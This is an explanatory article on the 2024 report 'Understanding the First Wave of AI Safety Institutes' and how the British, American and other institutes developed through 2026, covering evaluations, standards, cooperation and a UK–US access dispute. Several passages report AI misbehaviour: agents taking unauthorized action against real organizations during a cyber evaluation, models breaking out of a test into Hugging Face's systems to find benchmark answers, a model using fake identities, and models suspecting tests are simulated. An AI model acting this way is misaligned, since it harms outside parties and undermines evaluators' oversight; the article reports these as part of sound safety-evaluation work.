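# "Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" (2024) and how the institutes have developed since

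## The 2024 report and the institutes it describes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened a third in February 2024. None of the three had the power to regulate. By autumn 2024, four more jurisdictions had a comparable body or had promised one. The British and American governments have since renamed theirs, but "AI safety institute" is still the general term for such bodies.

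*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, was an early attempt to describe AI safety institutes as a type. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave", described what they had in common, and reviewed the main criticisms of them. Araujo, Fort and Guest wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which presented itself in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* as a nonpartisan think tank that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. IAPS answers to the board of Rethink Priorities, a Californian nonprofit that also runs IAPS's operations, and accepts no money from for-profit organizations. In *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.0 million for IAPS's salaries and running costs, under a program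 on potential risks from advanced AI.

"Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" was written by people from an organization that already thought these risks deserved a government's attention. The report reflects that view in places, such as when it calls the institutes "a promising institutional model" before turning to the complaints. This matters more for the report's judgments than for its descriptions, which readers can check against official documents.

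*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* is a policy brief of about forty pages that draws mainly on government web pages, press releases, strategy papers and other researchers' analyses. As a result, it is clearer about some institutes than others. The UK institute had already published test results, but the information available on the American one was mainly plans, and much of the material on Japan comes from a single set of slides, Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). The brief describes itself as "a simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription" and does not cover why such institutes arose.

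### Frontier models and safety evaluations

The institutes concentrate on frontier models. The UK's Government Office for Science, GO-Science (2023), used the government's definition of these: general-purpose AI models that are very good at many different kinds of task and at least equal to the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive, and an institute with this remit has to keep testing new systems. The British founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also brought in narrow systems, built for one specific task, if their potential for harm is high. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry.)

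A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can or will do in an area of serious risk. Araujo and colleagues list cyber, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, and the effectiveness of a model's safeguards.

To test whether a model could break into a company's computers, UK AISI builds a simulated company network with known weaknesses, gives the model the access an attacker would have after getting in, and records whether it can complete the attack by itself. In 2026 UK AISI ran two such simulations on a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model completed one of them in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three out of ten. These networks are easier targets than most real ones because, as UK AISI points out, they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized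 for setting off alerts. A high score is therefore evidence that a model could attack a small, badly defended network, but weaker evidence that it could attack a bank with a security team. By repeating tests on successive models, UK AISI also found that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

The IAPS brief and DSIT's founding paper for the British institute differ on what should happen after a worrying score. Araujo and colleagues describe what many people hoped evaluations would become, which is tests that should lead to predefined actions depending on whether a model passes. DSIT, describing the job the government actually gave the institute, wrote that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment. The institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

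### How the institutes began

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a broader and more commercial purpose. The government first announced the taskforce in March 2023 and put £100 million into it on April 24. Foundation models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data that can be used for many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In its April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the government compared the taskforce to its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce and emphasized economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capability. The money was to go into infrastructure and public procurement. The government also discussed safety, but largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

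The taskforce's emphasis shifted over the summer. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had assembled a team with more than fifty years of combined experience in the field. On September 7 the taskforce renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the change in a progress report published the same day (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It argued that more capable models could make cyberattacks and biological threats worse, and that a neutral third party had to evaluate the models so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

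On October 26, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent successor to the taskforce, the AI Safety Institute, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The institute launched on November 2, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to which the UK had invited governments and AI companies. It kept the taskforce's research staff and testing work. The rest of the taskforce's original mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. This administrative split partly explains the narrow focus on safety that later commentators treated as the defining feature of these institutes.

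The United States announced its institute a day before the British launch, while the Vice President and the Secretary of Commerce were in England for the summit. In *At the Direction of President Biden*, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could study emerging risks. It would also support the department's duties under the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued earlier that week.

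Japan's Prime Minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened on February 14, 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) lists its provisional tasks as studying criteria and standards for safety evaluation, examining evaluation methods, and working with its British and American counterparts. Nine ministries and central agencies took part, including the Cabinet Office, the police and the defense ministry.

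### Seven jurisdictions

As of October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. Several of these bodies did not have "AI safety institute" in their names. The researchers included them because other analysts already grouped them with the institutes, some of their own governments described them that way, and they acted as their jurisdictions' institutes internationally. For instance, the researchers expected Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and the EU AI Office to represent their jurisdictions when the institutes' international network met that November.

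| Jurisdiction and body | Activities | Funding | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| US, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024–25 | First wave |
| Japan, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear | First wave |
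| EU, AI Office | Codes of practice and regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up | Same period, but distinct |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | Research | US$37 million to set up, in 2022; later funding unclear | Potentially similar to the first wave |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million | Potentially similar to the first wave |
| France, AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

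Except in the Canadian row, the information comes from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey that Alex Petropoulos wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The survey draws mainly on documents, backed up by interviews, some of them with institutes' staff.

The figures in the funding column are not directly comparable. The British entry, "£100 million until 2030", combines two commitments. The £100 million was the taskforce's initial funding, from April 2023. DSIT then promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 funding again each year for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. Read literally, the entry would spread £100 million over seven years, which is much less than the government intended. The American $10 million covers a single year, and Congress decides on the next one. Canada's C$50 million covers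 five years, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and the European Commission moved its €46.5 million from existing budgets.

Singapore's figure is the hardest to use. It is a currency conversion of a S$50 million grant from 2022. *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, from the country's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, describes the grant as funding for a center on "trust technologies", such as methods for analyzing data without exposing private information. The center, at Nanyang Technological University, became Singapore's safety institute only on May 22, 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Outsiders don't seem to have known how much of the grant was left by then. The column is reliable enough to show little more than that Britain had made the largest long-term commitment to a dedicated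 safety institute, and that the US institute was small for a country with so many of the leading AI companies.

### Who belongs to the first wave

Araujo and colleagues define the first wave as the institutes that the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. They group these three together because the British process that culminated at Bletchley heavily influenced all of them, and because they share traits and functions centred on safety evaluations of advanced AI.

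The first ground is true, but it does not distinguish the three institutes from the others. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the research center Carnegie India, used the phrase "Bletchley effect" for the spread of institutes after the summit, and they counted Singapore, Canada and the EU among the places it reached. Britain was also not the only influence on the American and Japanese institutes. The American institute had a domestic source in the executive order, and Japan's had one in the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on international principles for AI that Japan led as president of the G7 in 2023. Japan AISI's account of its own background lists steps in that process both before and after the UK summit.

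Dates do not determine which bodies belong to the first wave either. The EU AI Office, Canada's funding and Singapore's designation all date from the first half of 2024, within a few months of the Japanese launch. Membership therefore has to depend on the second ground, the shared traits, which "Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" could apply only where there was enough information about a body. This makes "wave" a slightly misleading word for a type of institution.

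"Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" classes the EU AI Office apart from the first-wave institutes because it is a regulator. The office enforces the EU's AI Act and has a far wider mandate than any of them. The report still treats it as equivalent in many respects, since it has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models as a core activity, and works directly with the institutes as a partner. Petropoulos, in the Centre for Future Generations survey, took a harder line and wrote that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". Petropoulos argued that the Commission gave it the role only when governments announced the international network in May 2024, and that its design did not suit the work. More than a hundred days after its launch, the office had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, whereas the US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent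 alignment researcher, within 74 days. Slow hiring over one summer is weak evidence of poor design. The office's regulatory power is a better reason to class it apart, and both analyses agree on that.

A computer science institute and a metrology laboratory jointly run France's AI Evaluation Center, which does much the same kind of testing as the first-wave institutes. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless wondered whether it might begin a second wave, because French policy gave priority to innovation and had recast the next AI Safety Summit as an "AI Action Summit".

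"Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes" lists Singapore and Canada as "potentially similar" because there was too little information to classify them, not because they were found to be halfway to being first-wave institutes. Canada had promised money and named evaluations as a task, but there had been no public news since. Singapore had turned an existing center toward safety on the first-wave model, but it was unclear whether the center's work had changed. The Centre for Future Generations survey was a little more definite and credited Singapore with having already red-teamed a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses.

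The Chinese AI Safety Network does not appear in the table. Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in this group of Chinese organizations, which some analysts had described as China's equivalent of an institute. Its website was only in English, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the projects on it were the network's own or work that its members would have done anyway.

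## What defines a first-wave institute and what it does

Araujo and colleagues define a first-wave institute by its focus on safety, government involvement, and technical expertise. They add that such an institute is not responsible for all AI policy and has no complex bureaucracy or regulatory powers. The Chinese network seemed to lack government involvement.

### Traits and exclusions

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Araujo and colleagues take it from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. The declaration links frontier AI to particular safety risks, which come from people who misuse it and from models that do not act as humans intended. The effect of AI on hospital waiting lists, for example, falls outside this meaning. The focus is narrow because existing agencies already know their own sectors, while frontier models change so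 quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them. AI policy as a whole is too large for that body, and Araujo and colleagues would rather leave it to a group of agencies or a senior ministry.

Being part of the government gives an institute money and authority. Other agencies can share sensitive information with it that they would not give to a private group. Companies may also be more willing to let it test their models, because they could face tougher enforcement if they refuse. The institute has no regulatory powers of its own, so its bargaining position depends partly on whether companies believe another part of the government would compel them. A similar institute would have less bargaining power in a country that had ruled out regulation.

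Araujo and colleagues argue that regulatory powers would burden a technical body with extra administration and political fights over an economically important industry. They make a similar case against bureaucracy. Agencies that allocate budgets or distribute welfare need elaborate procedures to be fair and transparent, but a small group of experts with a few technical tasks can do without most of them and move faster. This argument is persuasive for research but less so for published test results, because these can affect a company's reputation and sales, and the company can reasonably expect a fair procedure.

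The evidence for the technical trait is mostly about hiring. The US and UK institutes both recruited well-known researchers. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on having AI systems debate each other so that humans can judge their answers. Araujo and colleagues give no comparable Japanese example. They also point out that governments have technical expertise elsewhere, such as in Safeguarded AI, a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. That program is governmental, technical and about safety, but it isn't called an AI safety institute. The traits are therefore not enough to identify one, and the definition has to depend partly on what the institutes do.

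### Why evaluations are at the center

Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, and see safety evaluations as connecting the three. Researchers design the tests, repeated tests can become standard protocols, and the results give officials in different countries shared facts to discuss. Evaluations also help governments make decisions because they produce findings about particular models. Companies and a few nonprofits began building the field of evaluation in late 2022 and early 2023, but independent evaluators alone could not keep pace with the industry.

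In October 2024, the claim that evaluations were central relied heavily on the UK institute, the only one that had published substantial results. The UK and US institutes then published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. The US institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and published its own evaluations under that name. In one, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American models.

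### Research

Much of the UK institute's research goes into tools for testing. The best known is Inspect, which it released as open-source software in April 2024 so that other researchers can rerun or adapt its tests. Inspect provides ready-made components for prompting a model, letting it use tools such as a web browser or a command line, continuing a conversation over many turns, and scoring the outcome. A second model can do the scoring. UK AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in August 2025.

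Another line of research concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. UK AISI's template from November 2024 covers "inability" arguments, in which a developer tries to show that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, here offensive hacking. The argument only works if the tests cover the relevant kinds of attack and the model has failed them despite serious efforts to get its best performance. Once a model can carry out the attacks, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse. UK AISI published an example of that kind of case in May 2025.

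The main American example is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1, which the US institute issued as a first public draft in July 2024. "Dual-use" means that a model has both beneficial and harmful applications. The draft gives developers guidance on identifying likely forms of misuse, setting thresholds for acceptable risk, and protecting models from theft, since someone who has a copy of a model can run it without the developer's monitoring. The institutes' functions overlap a good deal in practice. Araujo and colleagues classify the draft as research, though they admit that it borders on policy advice, and they also list it under standards.

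The institutes also fund outside research. In October 2024, UK AISI offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on the safety of AI in wider society. In February 2026, it announced 60 grants for alignment research from a fund that had reached £27 million with contributions from partners.

### Standards

Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing standards, which means working out good practice and writing it down as guidelines, and setting them, which means turning guidelines into official rules that are often enforceable. Organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally set standards, and they are slow because they consult widely. An AI safety institute can contribute expertise and money to speed up the process. The UK institute has concentrated on developing standards and, as of 2024, left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan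 Turing Institute leads.

Some kinds of evaluation may not be ready for a standard. In a 2024 plan for international work on AI standards, NIST listed testing methods among the urgent topics, but warned that red-teaming and measurements of how AI affects people in realistic settings might need more study first. One difficulty is that evaluators usually cap the computation an AI agent may use on a task. In 2026, UK AISI showed that raising this cap changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Two careful laboratories with different caps could therefore disagree about the same model. A useful standard would have to fix the cap or require evaluators to report results at several caps.

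### Cooperation

The institutes cooperate through summits, agreements with each other, and efforts to establish what scientists agree on. The summits have mainly served as deadlines for announcements. For example, the institutes' international network was announced at the Seoul summit. The agreements are more practical. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. In 2026, UK AISI made an agreement with Australia's new institute and issued a joint statement with Germany.

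The largest effort to build scientific consensus is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a decision by 30 governments at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. Its writers were to summarize existing research without recommending policies. The UK institute coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and the first full edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Shorter updates followed, including one on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on February 3, 2026. It involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, according to PR Newswire (2026). The British government commissioned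 this edition too, and the secretariat is still inside the UK institute.

Araujo and colleagues had wondered how the report could continue while representing more of the world, and suggested combining the institutes' network with a body like the UN. The UN instead set up its own scientific panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described the panel's first results, released on July 1. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers much more than safety, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so its work overlaps with the report's, but neither replaces the other. The UN panel has the stronger claim to speak for countries without an AI safety institute.

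### Kimi K3 as a worked example

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It planned to publish the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, for anyone to download by July 27. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its release.

The research consisted of two tests. One used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which UK AISI had earlier tested Mythos Preview. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The other test, ExploitBench,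 has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than how much help a member of the public could get from each product.

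This case clearly involved cooperation, since two governments tested one model and published joint findings. It contributes to standards more indirectly. The assessment contains no instructions for developers, but it specifies the network, the number of attempts and the token limit, which a common protocol would also have to specify. On the day the assessment was published, UK AISI also posted an account of a meeting in Seoul where the international network had worked on best practice for evaluations. A body such as ISO would still have to turn that work into an official standard.

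Kimi K3 also bears on how long defenders have before freely downloadable models match today's best closed models. A developer can monitor a closed model or withdraw it, but cannot recall weights once people have copied them. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

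AISI found the closed model that an open one matched and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short hacking tasks, which gives the four-month gap. On "The Last Ones", it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which gives the seven-month gap. AISI considered the second comparison weaker because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also had not tuned its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

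In October 2026, an outside researcher, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months, which is close to the upper end of that range (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag is shorter when measured by a single success. Kimi K3's one complete attack came only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", although Kimi K3's average attempt was much worse than those of the leading models. The shorter figure is the relevant one for a defender worried about a single successful break-in.

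The most capable closed models have also advanced since then. UK AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre to build harder test networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route in. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These results are much stronger evidence of danger to well-run organizations than the spring results.

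Tests like these carry risks. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since tightened the security of its testing environment and says work remains. A body that runs agents capable of attacking outsiders probably needs more procedure than was envisioned by Araujo and colleagues, who valued the institutes' freedom from complicated procedures.

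### Japan, the EU and the American host agency

Japan's institute fits awkwardly in the first wave because it said explicitly that it would not do research and development. Araujo and colleagues describe it as "downstream" of the British and American institutes. Those two would create tests, and the Japanese one would adopt them through partnerships, examine methods and help to write standards. It had already published a document that matched Japan's AI guidelines for businesses to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. If surveys of other people's methods counted as research, so would the work of a great many government offices. The three functions therefore seem to describe the institutes as a group better than they describe each member. Evaluation is closer to a common feature than research is, since even Japan's more modest tasks were largely about how to evaluate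 AI.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, fits the functions well but breaks two of the exclusions, because it has a wide mandate and enforces law. According to the Centre for Future Generations survey, the wide mandate requires the office to balance safety against aims such as innovation and AI adoption.

The EU AI Office's codes of practice are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow one must prove that it complies with the AI Act by more burdensome means. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled these obligations to begin in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine providers to begin in August 2026. The UK institute can publish a worrying result and try to persuade the developer to act on it, while the EU designed its system so that officials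 could also impose fines.

The US institute had no such powers, and its place inside NIST makes it hard to say which work was its own. Araujo and colleagues credit it with plans to set standards and cite three NIST documents from 2024, but only the draft on misuse risk came from the institute itself. NIST also had a separate program for evaluating AI, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Being inside a standards agency gave the US institute expertise and contacts that the British institute had to find elsewhere, which probably explains why standards were so prominent in the American plans. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the documents were an early step and that neither NIST nor its institute was really setting standards yet.

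## Narrow focus, duplication and dependence on companies

Araujo and colleagues end their report with other analysts' criticisms of the first-wave institutes. Some thought the institutes focused too much on safety evaluations, some that they duplicated the work of existing organizations, and some that they relied too heavily on AI companies. This reliance became an urgent problem in September 2026, when the UK institute lost early access to new American models.

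### Narrow focus

In May 2024, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued that evaluations are not enough to ensure a model is safe. In Araujo and colleagues' summary of the argument, developers can game benchmarks and red-teaming, which also cover bias and unfairness poorly. Testing a model in isolation also reveals little about its effects in the many settings where people use it.

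Better tests can reduce gaming. For example, if an institute keeps its questions secret, a developer can't train a model on the answers. Institutes now also have to keep the answers from the models themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a cyber evaluation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the benchmark's solutions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models often decide on poor grounds that the people in a test are simulated, which makes their bad behavior harder to interpret.

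The problem of context is different, because laboratory tests cannot show whether overworked nurses will notice when a model suggests the wrong dose. Araujo and colleagues would leave such studies to health agencies, which can do them only if they also have staff who understand AI. The UK institute's official role never included certifying systems as safe, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is a weaker objection to that role than to some people's hopes for the institute.

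Other critics complained that safety work holds companies back. Most were American interest groups worried about competition with China, though some European groups made similar complaints about the EU's AI Act. The objection applies more to regulators than to the first-wave institutes, which could not impose limits on anyone. A voluntary test takes some of a developer's staff time and perhaps causes a short delay.

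Some British commentators have since argued that safety work helps the economy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth over the next decade. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the testing firms and think tanks that have grown around the UK institute with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. These figures don't settle whether safety work helps the economy, because none of them measures what testing costs developers or how much trust it creates.

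Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes respond to both groups of critics by publishing their priorities in order, with their reasons for tackling some problems first and their plans for the rest. They give the example of NIST's plan for AI standards, which briefly explains how NIST chose its priority topics. People concerned about bias could then see when an institute expected to address it, but publishing priorities would do little to satisfy people who want less safety work overall.

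Outsiders keep proposing more work for the UK institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support a British industry of AI testing firms, partly by helping to write the requirements for government contracts. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's remit and would need a political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff and say it should not become a research funder, although it already runs a large grant program.

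### Duplication

As of 2024, only high-income countries had set up institutes. China had attended the safety summits but preferred to cooperate through the UN, where developing countries also have a voice. Araujo and colleagues accept that institutes could waste effort and blur responsibility if they take on work that an international organization already has the experts and authority to do. They reply that the institutes could lend expertise to these slower organizations and benefit in return from their wider membership and legitimacy.

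A month earlier, Fort (2024) had worked out this reply for standards in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, which then had 39 participating members and had published 31 standards. It acts on proposals from its members rather than setting its own agenda, and typically revises a standard only every five years. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards. The subcommittee's members are general standards organizations that mostly lack deep expertise in AI and represent the views of domestic stakeholders, which could allow companies to dominate. Fort thought the institutes could counter this by advising the members on the public's behalf.

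Fort compared three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help. In the table, "responsiveness" means the ability to keep up with changes in AI, and "legitimacy" means how broad the participation and support are.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
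| US and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global membership, through ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

Fort would use all three groups for different purposes. For instance, the Seoul signatories could agree on thresholds quickly and later submit them to ISO and IEC. This answers the charge of duplication well, because the institutes would do work that the subcommittee does badly. But Fort also acknowledged that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, which is hard to reconcile with the case for keeping them small and specialized.

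Institutes can also duplicate each other's work. In 2024 most of them concentrated on general evaluations that were not specific to their own countries, and Araujo and colleagues expected each additional institute to contribute less. They suggested that countries specialize. Japan and the Netherlands, which matter in the chip supply chain, could work on governing computing power, while the UK and Canada did research and the EU and Brazil regulated. Small neighboring countries could share a regional institute. The institutes' international network could also have tiers, in which core members would see most of the information and accept limits on their activities, while outer members would see less and have more freedom. One difficulty with specialization, which Araujo and colleagues raise, is how a pure research institute would share information about a model with one inside a regulator.

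They also argue that some duplication is useful because it provides extra lines of defense. A second institute may catch what another has missed, but only if the two work independently. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. This saves them from building their own, but a fault in Inspect could mislead all of them.

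### The international network

In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to form the network. They wanted their technical work to be complementary and compatible. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and several of them had no institute yet. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, its members were nine countries and the EU. Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy were not listed.

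The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which the network presented in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those for cybersecurity. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes most of the work they had done together.

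The network therefore adopted a loose form of specialization by letting members lead particular tests, a much smaller step than assigning whole subjects to countries. The only regional member at the San Francisco meeting was the EU, whose AI Office already existed. The network began without formal tiers, but the British and American institutes formed an informal one. They tested unreleased models together under their own agreement, while the network's first joint test used a model that anyone could already download. The members included Kenya, which slightly addressed the complaint about rich countries, but not China.

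### Dependence on companies

An institute needs a developer's permission to test a model before its release. The US institute signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship between the institutes and leading companies as productive. Critics feared this relationship could lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. If an institute's staff publish a damaging result, they may lose access to the company's next model, so they have a reason to soften their findings. Critics also worried that governments with a working voluntary arrangement would lose interest in binding rules.

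Araujo and colleagues recommend that institutes be transparent and keep to technical work, leaving regulation to other agencies that they can advise. Companies would then find it easier to cooperate with the institutes. But companies expect institutes to protect their trade secrets in return for access, which conflicts with transparency. An institute without regulatory powers also needs companies' goodwill more than a regulator does, so separating the two roles could strengthen the incentive to please companies.

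Araujo and colleagues concede that putting technical experts and regulatory power in a single agency could have benefits. The agency's rules could be technically sounder and better suited to the industry, and experts from universities and civil society might find it easier to help write them. Araujo and colleagues leave the choice open, as a trade-off that the institutes would face as they evolved.

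### The 2026 dispute over British access

On July 8, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK institute was receiving recent frontier models before their release, according to eWeek. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

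In early September, Anthropic left the UK institute out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which had never happened with an Anthropic model before (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). In July, the institute had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test. This sequence fits the critics' fear that companies would punish an institute for bad news. However, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic had not given a reason for its decision or connected it with the July findings.

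Another explanation appeared on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day. A senior American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only certain US organizations could use the model and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic was following the administration's wishes than punishing the institute, though the company declined to comment.

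The request came after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK institute would not get to test these models either.

The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give the UK institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9, so the institute went without that model for at least a month.

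The American security argument makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is safer to share once defenders have had time to fix them. But by the same argument, Britain has a reason to want the model early, so that it can protect its own hospitals and banks.

The dispute showed that the UK institute needs the US government's consent as well as the companies'. According to published accounts, the White House made a request rather than an order, yet Anthropic appears to have complied. The US government had this influence even though its own arrangements with developers were largely voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the commitment that the White House and leading AI companies released that October as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. American companies have strong reasons to stay on good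 terms with their own government, and these evidently outweighed their years of cooperation with the UK institute.

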